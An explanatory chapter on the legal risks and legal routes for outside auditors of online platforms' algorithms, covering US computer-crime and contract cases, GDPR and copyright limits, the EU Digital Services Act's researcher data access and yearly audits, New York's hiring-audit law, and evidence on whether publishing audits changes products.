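Users' own records are one of the best checks on a company's data, but an auditor who collects them may break the site's rules or privacy law. Many sites' terms of service forbid scraping and false accounts. Harpenau and colleagues mention rulings in favour of auditors who broke such terms, but consider the legal position uncertain. The law also differs between countries, and a method that is not a crime may still lead to an expensive lawsuit.

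### Creating false accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, anyone who opened an account under a false name could be prosecuted.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, were among the researchers who went to court in 2016 over the threat of prosecution. They planned to post invented job seekers and vacancies on recruitment sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. Each profile and vacancy would have stated that it was fictitious. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section did not expect a prosecution, but testified that one was not impossible.

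In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the planned research was not a crime. The court divided the internet into public areas, which anyone may enter, and private areas behind a barrier such as a password. It held that terms of service are not such a barrier because they are long, few people read them and companies often change them, so they give too little warning for criminal liability. Making it a crime to break them would also let each website owner write its own criminal law. Because the wording of the CFAA was ambiguous, the court chose the narrower reading, as courts generally do with criminal statutes.

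The court did not decide whether a company can make further visits unauthorised by sending a researcher a cease-and-desist letter. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

The Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held by six votes to three that people do not violate the CFAA by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) describes the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either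 may or may not enter that part of the system, whatever the motive. An auditor therefore does not violate the CFAA merely by looking for evidence against the company.

The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the Court left open whether only a technical barrier counts as a gate. The Justice Department narrowed the remaining risk in May 2022, when it announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not be enough for federal charges. However, a later administration can withdraw this policy.

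A company can still sue for breach of contract, because that claim rests on the promise a user made by accepting the terms, not on the computer intrusion that the CFAA covers. The court in *Sandvig* said expressly that breaking the terms might have consequences under civil law.

### Scraping public pages

A dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public profiles and sold analyses of them to employers, shows the difference between violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and breaching a site's terms. In April 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public pages probably did not violate the CFAA. That November, a lower court ruled that hiQ had nevertheless broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. A university that publishes its findings for free has no such business at risk, but it would still have to pay lawyers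 if sued.

An auditor can reduce the contract risk by scraping without logging in. In January 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Logged-out scraping may be enough to study a shop's default search results, but not personalised ones.

### Collecting users' data

A company can stop an audit without suing by closing the auditors' accounts. Facebook did this to researchers at New York University in August 2021. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, Ad Observer, which recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them.

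Mike Clark, a Facebook product manager, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (2021). The extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and explanations of why a person saw an advertisement. Some of this information was about people who had not installed the extension. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched it, and in October 2020 gave them 45 days to stop. It later offered them a dataset on the targeting of 2020 election advertisements, which they declined.

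An article in Tech Policy Press, *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, replied that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose advertisements were public and already in Facebook's own archive. Clark's offer of data also did not meet one purpose of the project, which was to have a record that did not come from Facebook. A month later, Facebook disclosed an error in its dataset for other academics, which shows why a separate record mattered.

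Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021). Within days, a senior FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The settlement therefore did not force Facebook's decision, though the company could still reasonably worry about how a browser extension handled other people's data.

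The German group AlgorithmWatch launched a similar project in March 2020 to study how Instagram ranks pictures. More than 1,500 people installed its browser add-on, according to Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. Facebook, which owned Instagram, said the project broke Instagram's terms and mentioned a "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and closed the project on 13 July 2021. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them," and said the company had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy. No court examined whether the add-on was lawful.

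European law makes part of Facebook's objection a real concern. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, even if that person has made it public. A volunteer can consent to sharing their own history, but not on behalf of friends whose posts appear in it. The auditor needs another legal basis for using the friends' data, such as a university's public task or a legitimate interest that the friends' rights do not override. Data that reveal someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation need further justification.

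The GDPR makes some allowances for research. An auditor who scrapes thousands of profiles does not have to notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but must protect the data and take other steps, such as publishing a notice about the study. National laws add exemptions for journalism and academic work, but these vary by country.

Regulators have given auditors little specific help. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines mainly cover platforms' duties and have no chapter on scraping, data donation or researchers' access. However, auditors can test compliance with one of those duties. Under the guidelines, platforms should stop collecting data for profiling while a user has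 chosen a feed without it. An auditor could use a test account to watch cooking videos in that feed for a week, then switch back to the profiled feed. If the profiled feed immediately filled with cooking videos, the platform would probably have kept profiling the account.

### Bypassing technical barriers

The legal risk rises sharply if an auditor uses somebody else's password or gets round a block. A password is the clearest example of a gate in the *Van Buren* sense. Changing IP addresses to escape a block is less clear-cut, but the auditor would then find it harder to argue that they thought the company allowed the visits.

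Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An auditor who breaks a shopping app's encryption to see how it ranks products could violate the ban even without publishing any of its code. There is an exemption for good-faith security research, but a ranking that favours the company is not normally a security flaw.

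In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption from section 1201 for research on bias and other problems in generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came from platforms' control over their own services, not from section 1201. An exemption would therefore not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

EU copyright law is more favourable to universities. A 2019 directive allows research organisations to copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it, and a contract cannot take this right away. Companies may still protect the security of their networks, and the GDPR still applies to any personal data in the copies.

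### Publishing the findings

X Corp.'s lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) shows how publication can turn a minor breach of terms into a claim for millions. CCDH, a non-profit, had collected 9,615 public tweets from ten previously banned accounts that Twitter had reinstated under Elon Musk. In February 2023 it reported that these accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year from advertising. X alleged that CCDH had also searched tweets through Brandwatch, an analytics service, using a foundation's login details.

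X sued in July 2023, claiming that advertisers' reactions to CCDH's publications had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024) rejected every claim:

| Claim | CCDH's alleged conduct | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraping tweets | The lost income resulted from the report, and CCDH could not have foreseen it when it accepted the terms in 2019 |
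| Violation of the CFAA | Using a borrowed login for Brandwatch | X's spending on an investigation and lawyers was not a loss from technological harm |
| Interference with X's contract with Brandwatch (two claims) | Using the same login | CCDH had not induced Brandwatch to do anything, and the lost income resulted from what CCDH published |

X conceded that it had not alleged any damage that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the tweets and thrown them away. X was therefore seeking compensation for CCDH's criticism without suing for defamation, which would have required it to prove the criticism false. The judge wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He threw out the contract and interference claims under a California law that lets defendants quickly end lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. An auditor sued somewhere without such a law might have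 to pay for a much longer case.

The decision protects auditors less than the result suggests, because the court did not decide whether CCDH had broken X's terms or whether a ban on such research violates public policy. The court also discussed earlier cases in which Planned Parenthood recovered its security costs from activists who had secretly filmed its staff. Planned Parenthood would probably have spent that money even if the activists had published nothing. A company that could show similar direct and foreseeable costs from scraping would have a better claim than X did.

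X appealed, arguing that the case is about data security, not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The appeals court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

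Publishing can also lead to a claim that the auditor revealed a trade secret. In the United States and the EU, such a claim generally depends on how the auditor got the information. Working out a ranking formula from public results is usually lawful, although a contract may restrict it. Publishing a leaked copy of the formula is much riskier, and so is revealing data the auditor promised to keep confidential.

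Careful wording reduces the risk of a defamation claim. An auditor can use data to support the statement "The shop's own products rank four places higher than similar products". "The shop rigs its results to cheat customers" is riskier because it also alleges intent, which outside tests can rarely prove. This matters especially in England, where a publisher who relies on truth as a defence has to prove that the statement is true.

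### The companies' reasons for restricting access

In the best-known misuse of Facebook data, an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data through a personality quiz, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of people who had never taken it. Facebook's spokesperson Andy Stone cited the scandal to defend closing the NYU accounts, and noted that the company had paid a $5 billion fine. The Tech Policy Press article objects that Facebook used the scandal against researchers who had done nothing comparable. Even so, Facebook could not safely assume that an extension made by a university was harmless.

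Companies also face huge numbers of scrapers whose purpose they do not know. LinkedIn blocked about 95 million scraping attempts a day, according to a ruling cited in the CCDH case. Automated requests can slow a website down, and fraudsters can use scraped profiles to deceive people.

An audit rarely needs enough requests to cause such problems. Two groups of 4,520 searches, spread evenly over a week, amount to

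9,040 / 10,080 minutes ≈ 0.9 searches a minute.

In the CCDH case, the judge did not believe that collecting 9,615 public tweets had endangered X's servers or its users' security. He thought X wanted to prevent unflattering conclusions about its platform, which he called "entirely reasonable from a business point of view". A ban on scraping can both protect security and limit criticism, so an auditor should look at how a company applies it. A company that tolerates commercial scrapers but pursues its critics is probably not acting mainly to protect its users.

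The threat of a lawsuit affects research even when companies lose in court. The order in the CCDH case cites a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that they had cancelled, delayed or changed more than 100 studies of X. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit. The survey does not show how many of the studies would have gone ahead otherwise.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

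A safe harbour would protect researchers from legal claims as long as they followed certain rules. Companies could offer one without a new law. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms to allow journalism and research that protected users' privacy, but Facebook did not agree.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a similar proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asking AI companies to promise not to sue researchers over good-faith research or suspend their accounts for it. The second promise matters because auditors can't test some chatbots without an account. Some AI companies already protected researchers who looked for security flaws, but those protections don't necessarily cover an audit of whether a chatbot favours advertisers.

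The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators first announced in December 2021, would have given a legal safe harbour to researchers and journalists who collected platform data with suitable privacy safeguards. Congress did not pass it, and a 2023 version lapsed in January 2025. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data, which reduces the need to scrape but does not protect everyone who scrapes.

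Any safe harbour has to define who qualifies. One limited to universities would have excluded AlgorithmWatch and The Markup but covered an academic like Kogan. Basing eligibility on how researchers collect, store and share data would exclude careless academics and still protect careful journalists.

### What an auditor can do beforehand

An auditor who asks volunteers for data should tell them exactly what the software records and let them see the data before it leaves their computer. The software can also remove other people's names and posts before sending the data. These steps address much of Facebook's privacy objection, although the auditor still needs a legal basis for processing any remaining personal data.

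Collecting less data also reduces the risk. To test whether a shop favours its own brands, a browser extension needs details of the products on the page, but not the customer's name, address or payment details. A study of a social media feed is harder to limit in this way because the posts themselves are personal data.

A lawyer should review the plan before collection starts, since deleting data later does not undo a breach. The review should cover the site's current terms, the countries where the volunteers live, any logins or technical barriers, and who would pay for a defence. The team should also decide in advance how to respond to a cease-and-desist letter, because continuing after one may be riskier than the original visits. In the EU, a study that processes sensitive data on a large scale also needs a formal privacy risk assessment.

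The auditor should normally give the company a chance to respond before publication. The reply may explain a finding, as Instacart's answers about its prices did. But a company that learns of an audit too early can change its system or close the accounts used for the audit, so it is safer to save the evidence first and then send the findings with a deadline to reply.

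## Using legal rights of access and required audits

An auditor in the EU can sometimes request data instead of scraping it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Article 37 makes the same companies pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act. Before the DSA, independent research on platforms was either in a legal grey zone or relied on close collaboration with the companies, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

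### A request under Article 40

The Act has separate rules for data that anyone can see on a service and data that the company keeps private. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. Staff of non-profit organisations can qualify, so a group like AlgorithmWatch could apply.

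Only "vetted researchers", who must belong to a research organisation such as a university, can access internal data. The Irish authority Coimisiún na Meán's guide for applicants, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, adds that they must promise to publish their results free of charge. They do not have to be based in the EU. A consultancy working for a rival seller would not qualify, and a newsroom probably wouldn't either.

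Suppose a university team wants to know whether a marketplace kept certain changes to its search page because they sold more of its own brands. The request would go through four steps:

1. The team applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. It can use the coordinator in its own country, but the one in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland, and for Amazon it is Luxembourg.
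2. The coordinator has 80 working days to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the team why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it does not have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
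4. The team receives the data, or analyses them in a secure computing environment that the company or somebody else runs.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), a "delegated act" that took effect on 29 October 2025, contains the detailed rules. Researchers can request data such as A/B test results, the prices advertisers pay per click, and the prices and quantities of goods sold. Under the rules, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing a request, but they may justify stricter security.

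The company still knows far more than the researchers about what data it has. It must publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue need not be complete. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that if the company objects to a request, the coordinator and the researchers have little opportunity to check the objection. If a paper by the company's engineers mentions an experiment, it could help to show that records of it exist.

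The company also learns what the researchers are investigating, because their request describes the data they want. The researchers should therefore ask for records from before the request and compare a sample of them with copies that users saved. This check is needed even when researchers have a legal right to the data, because a company can leave out records by mistake, as Facebook did.

### How requests have fared

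In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), Pierri, Araujo and colleagues expected the first decisions on access to internal data in late February 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Most of the applications concerned social media, and common topics were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

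None of those 49 applications had succeeded by mid-September, when even the newest was about 80 working days old. The figure comes from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026). Weller said coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants, who need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and a separate application for each platform. She also called the companies' data catalogues underdeveloped and superficial.

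These demands favour well-funded teams. Pierri and colleagues, who took part in a pilot programme for the new procedure, say that researchers need data to win a grant but need a grant to get through the application for data. The procedure was less than a year old in September, so the delays may be early problems that will ease, but an auditor who needs a result within a year should not depend on the procedure.

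The Commission has enforced the right to public data more actively. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments on access to such data, and in October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give adequate access. In December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms barred even eligible researchers from scraping public data.

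Such cases do little for an individual researcher whom a platform has refused. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that the Commission looks for a systemic problem rather than giving an opinion on individual refusals. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the Act.

Pierri and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Act left out large language models. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, bringing the number of services under the strictest rules to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply. Vetted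 researchers will then be able to request records that outside tests of ChatGPT's advertisements lacked, such as records of advertisers' bids and of how OpenAI matches advertisements to conversations.

### Does self-preferencing count as a systemic risk?

Article 40 covers only research on "systemic risks" in the EU and on what companies do to reduce them. The Act lists these risks as the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and security; and gender-based violence and harm to health or minors. The list does not include self-preferencing or unfair competition.

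A team could still argue that self-preferencing is covered, because the fundamental rights on the list include "a high level of consumer protection". If a ranking leads millions of shoppers to pay more or buy worse products, it plausibly harms consumers on a large scale. The Act also expressly includes risks that arise from a service's algorithms. And the delegated act mentions the prices and quantities of goods, which suggests that the law is about more than harmful posts.

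A platform could answer that the EU wrote a different law for this problem. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* explains that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bans self-preferencing in rankings, covers some of the same services "for different reasons and with different types of provisions". The platform could also argue that the harm is too small to be systemic. The experiment by Farronato and colleagues would support this argument, because shoppers easily found similar products when Amazon's brands were hidden.

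A team's application therefore has a better chance if it focuses on harm to consumers rather than to rivals. For example, asking whether guests pay more because a booking site ranks hotels by commission fits the Act's wording, but asking whether the site treats hotels fairly may not. No application of any kind had succeeded by September, so it was not yet clear how coordinators would decide.

Access to Amazon's data also depends on a court case. Amazon lost a challenge to its designation in the EU's General Court and has appealed, according to Peers. If it wins, Article 40 may no longer apply to its shop.

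The DMA gives the businesses and customers who use a gatekeeper's service some rights to data, and lets them authorise somebody else to receive it. Independent researchers have no right to data under the DMA, but an auditor could work with several hundred sellers to obtain continuous records of their sales and of how customers responded to their products. Customers could pass on their own histories. An outcome-based test also needs the sales of the gatekeeper's own products, which would still have to come from the company or from estimates.

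Rival search engines are in a stronger position. Search Engine Journal reports that a binding decision under the DMA in July 2026 required Google to share search data with competitors, and that chatbots with search functions can qualify. The Commission can also demand data and explanations of algorithms from any gatekeeper, so an auditor who finds suspicious rankings can send the Commission the evidence and suggest what to request.

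The gap between the two laws may be temporary. On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited public comment on how the DSA is working, including how it interacts with other EU laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### The yearly audits

Under Article 37, each very large platform or search engine must hire an independent firm once a year to check whether it has met its obligations under the DSA. The company must give the firm access to its data and premises. The firm's opinion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative opinion, the company has a month to explain how it will fix the problem or why it won't. It later publishes the audit report but may remove confidential information.

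The DSA requires a platform to describe the main criteria of its recommender system and, if it is very large, to offer at least one version that does not use profiling. These audits do not test whether a ranking is neutral, and a shop that ranks its own brands higher could meet both requirements. The auditor should object only if brand ownership is one of the main criteria and the shop has not disclosed this.

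*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors checked recommender systems in the first round of reports, published in late 2024. One accounting firm, EY, audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another, KPMG, audited TikTok. Platforms that offer several versions of a recommender system must let users choose between them, and the auditors tested this in different ways.

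| Service | What the auditor checked | Evidence in the public report |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Whether recommendations changed after a user changed the settings | A statement that the settings had an influence, with no measure of how much |
| Facebook and Instagram | Whether users could easily find and change the option | A statement that the option was available, in nearly identical reports |
| TikTok | Whether changing the options properly altered recommendations throughout the period | An admission that KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system |

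TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other services received positive ones on similarly thin evidence. Solarova and colleagues suggest the system may reward auditors for claiming more than they can show. With only four reports and two firms, other explanations are possible. TikTok may have kept worse records, and KPMG may have been stricter. The published reports also leave out confidential annexes, which could contain the missing measurements.

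Solarova and colleagues trace the weakness to methods borrowed from financial auditing, which confirm that a control exists and works on the day of the inspection. A feed that constantly retrains and changes can behave differently a week later. They recommend adding tests with simulated users, a method they work on themselves. To take invented figures, a test on YouTube might show that switching personalisation off replaced 70 percent of the first 50 videos, while two identical accounts differed in 20 percent. Anyone could see from this that the setting had a real effect, and another auditor could check the result.

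Auditors who rely on the company's own explanations may repeat its mistakes. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34 percent of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the reports on 1 December, while companies were still publishing them. Four topics recurred in the filings of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Self-preferencing was not one of them. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports measure companies against the risks named in the Act and do not establish whether users are safe.

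In one 2026 report, an auditor gave a failing rating to the company that paid it. Pornhub had again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger their privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first such rating had not led Pornhub to change its policy.

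### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Under the DSA, the audited company chooses its auditor, so a firm that gives a harsh opinion may lose the client the next year. A large platform can also be worth far more to an accounting firm as a customer for other services than as an audit client. To limit these conflicts of interest, the DSA requires that the auditor has not sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, does not work for it for more than ten years in a row and does not accept a fee that depends on the result.

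One advantage of the arrangement is that taxpayers do not have to pay for the audits. Regulators would also struggle to employ enough specialists to do all of them, and a firm under contract can see things that no outsider can. The negative opinions on TikTok and Pornhub suggest that auditors are influenced to some degree by concern for their professional reputations, but the opinions do not show how often other auditors gave a client the benefit of the doubt.

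*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides better evidence about the conflict of interest, from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The regulator changed the rules for a random group of plants by assigning their auditors at random, paying the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and having other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

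The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the money or the repeat measurements mattered most. Checking a recommender system also involves more judgement than reading a pollution meter, which makes a lenient opinion harder to prove wrong. Even so, regulators could copy the method. The Commission already charges very large platforms an annual supervisory fee, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the audit firms itself. External auditors could meanwhile repeat parts of the published audits, such as the YouTube settings test, which needs only a few dozen accounts.

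### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, leaves employers to decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview can skip the audit and publish nothing.

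Employers covered by the law must publish a summary with the audit date, the data source and the selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The summary also gives each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, much like the approval ratio that Upstart's monitor used. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit does not test whether the tool picks good employees.

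Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The compliance rate is unknown because outsiders cannot tell which of the other employers used a tool that the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know how an employer ranked them. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

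The DSA avoids the first of these problems because the Commission designates the companies that must be audited. Companies can challenge their designation in court, as Amazon has done, but they cannot exempt themselves.

### Access in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of Article 40 yet. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create a system of data access for research into online safety, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). In September 2026 an expert taskforce recommended clearer legal guidance on scraping in the public interest, common standards for data donation, and an independent body, set up by law, to accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data (Gardener, 2026, *Final report*).

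Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, expects the new body to take time because the government still has to decide on its funding, design and powers. Better guidance on scraping could come sooner and would help people who audit shops as well as those who audit social media. The proposed access to internal data probably would not help auditors of shops, since a shop that favours its own chargers is not an online safety problem. For now, a British auditor of such a system may do better by having individuals request their own data, the method that revealed Uber's share of fares.

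Researchers in the United States have no general federal right to platforms' data. Senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act after earlier versions failed. Platforms have also reduced the access they give voluntarily. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. American universities can apply under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU.

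### Does publicity change products?

Without a regulator's backing, most external auditors can only publish what they find. The best-known test of whether publishing works is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. It repeated *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, on the same three companies and added two that the first audit had not named. *Gender Shades* had tested how well the companies' software could identify a person's gender from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament, and found that it made by far the most errors on women with darker skin.

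| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still made about as many errors as the named companies had before. This suggests that publicity helped, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved over the same period too. The named companies could also have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test. A fresh set of photographs would have shown whether the software had improved more generally.

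Fixing these errors also suited the companies, because more accurate software is easier to sell, whereas correcting deployer bias reduces a company's income. Google stopped putting its own health service first and Instacart ended its price tests after publicity, but Instacart also faced a federal investigation, and neither company gave up a large part of its revenue. Publicity alone is less likely to work when the bias is very profitable.

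### Judging a published audit

A reader can apply the same five questions to an external audit, a commissioned one or a company's own report.

1. **Who set the question?** A positive opinion under Article 37 means that the auditor thinks the company met its duties under the DSA. It does not answer a question that the law never asked, such as whether a shop favours its own products.
2. **What did the auditor see?** A good report gives the dates, the number of cases and how the auditor obtained them. It also makes clear whether the auditor tested the live service or something the company had prepared. "We inspected the system" is weak evidence without these details.
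3. **What did the report leave out?** Companies can have good reasons to remove trade secrets, but a reader should check whether the missing parts include the results themselves, as they did in much of the work on Upstart's model. It also matters whether the company could block publication.
4. **Could somebody else repeat the test?** The report should define its measures and publish its code, search terms or test accounts' routines.
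5. **Did the company fix anything?** An announcement is not enough. The best evidence is a later test by somebody else, using new cases that the company has not seen.
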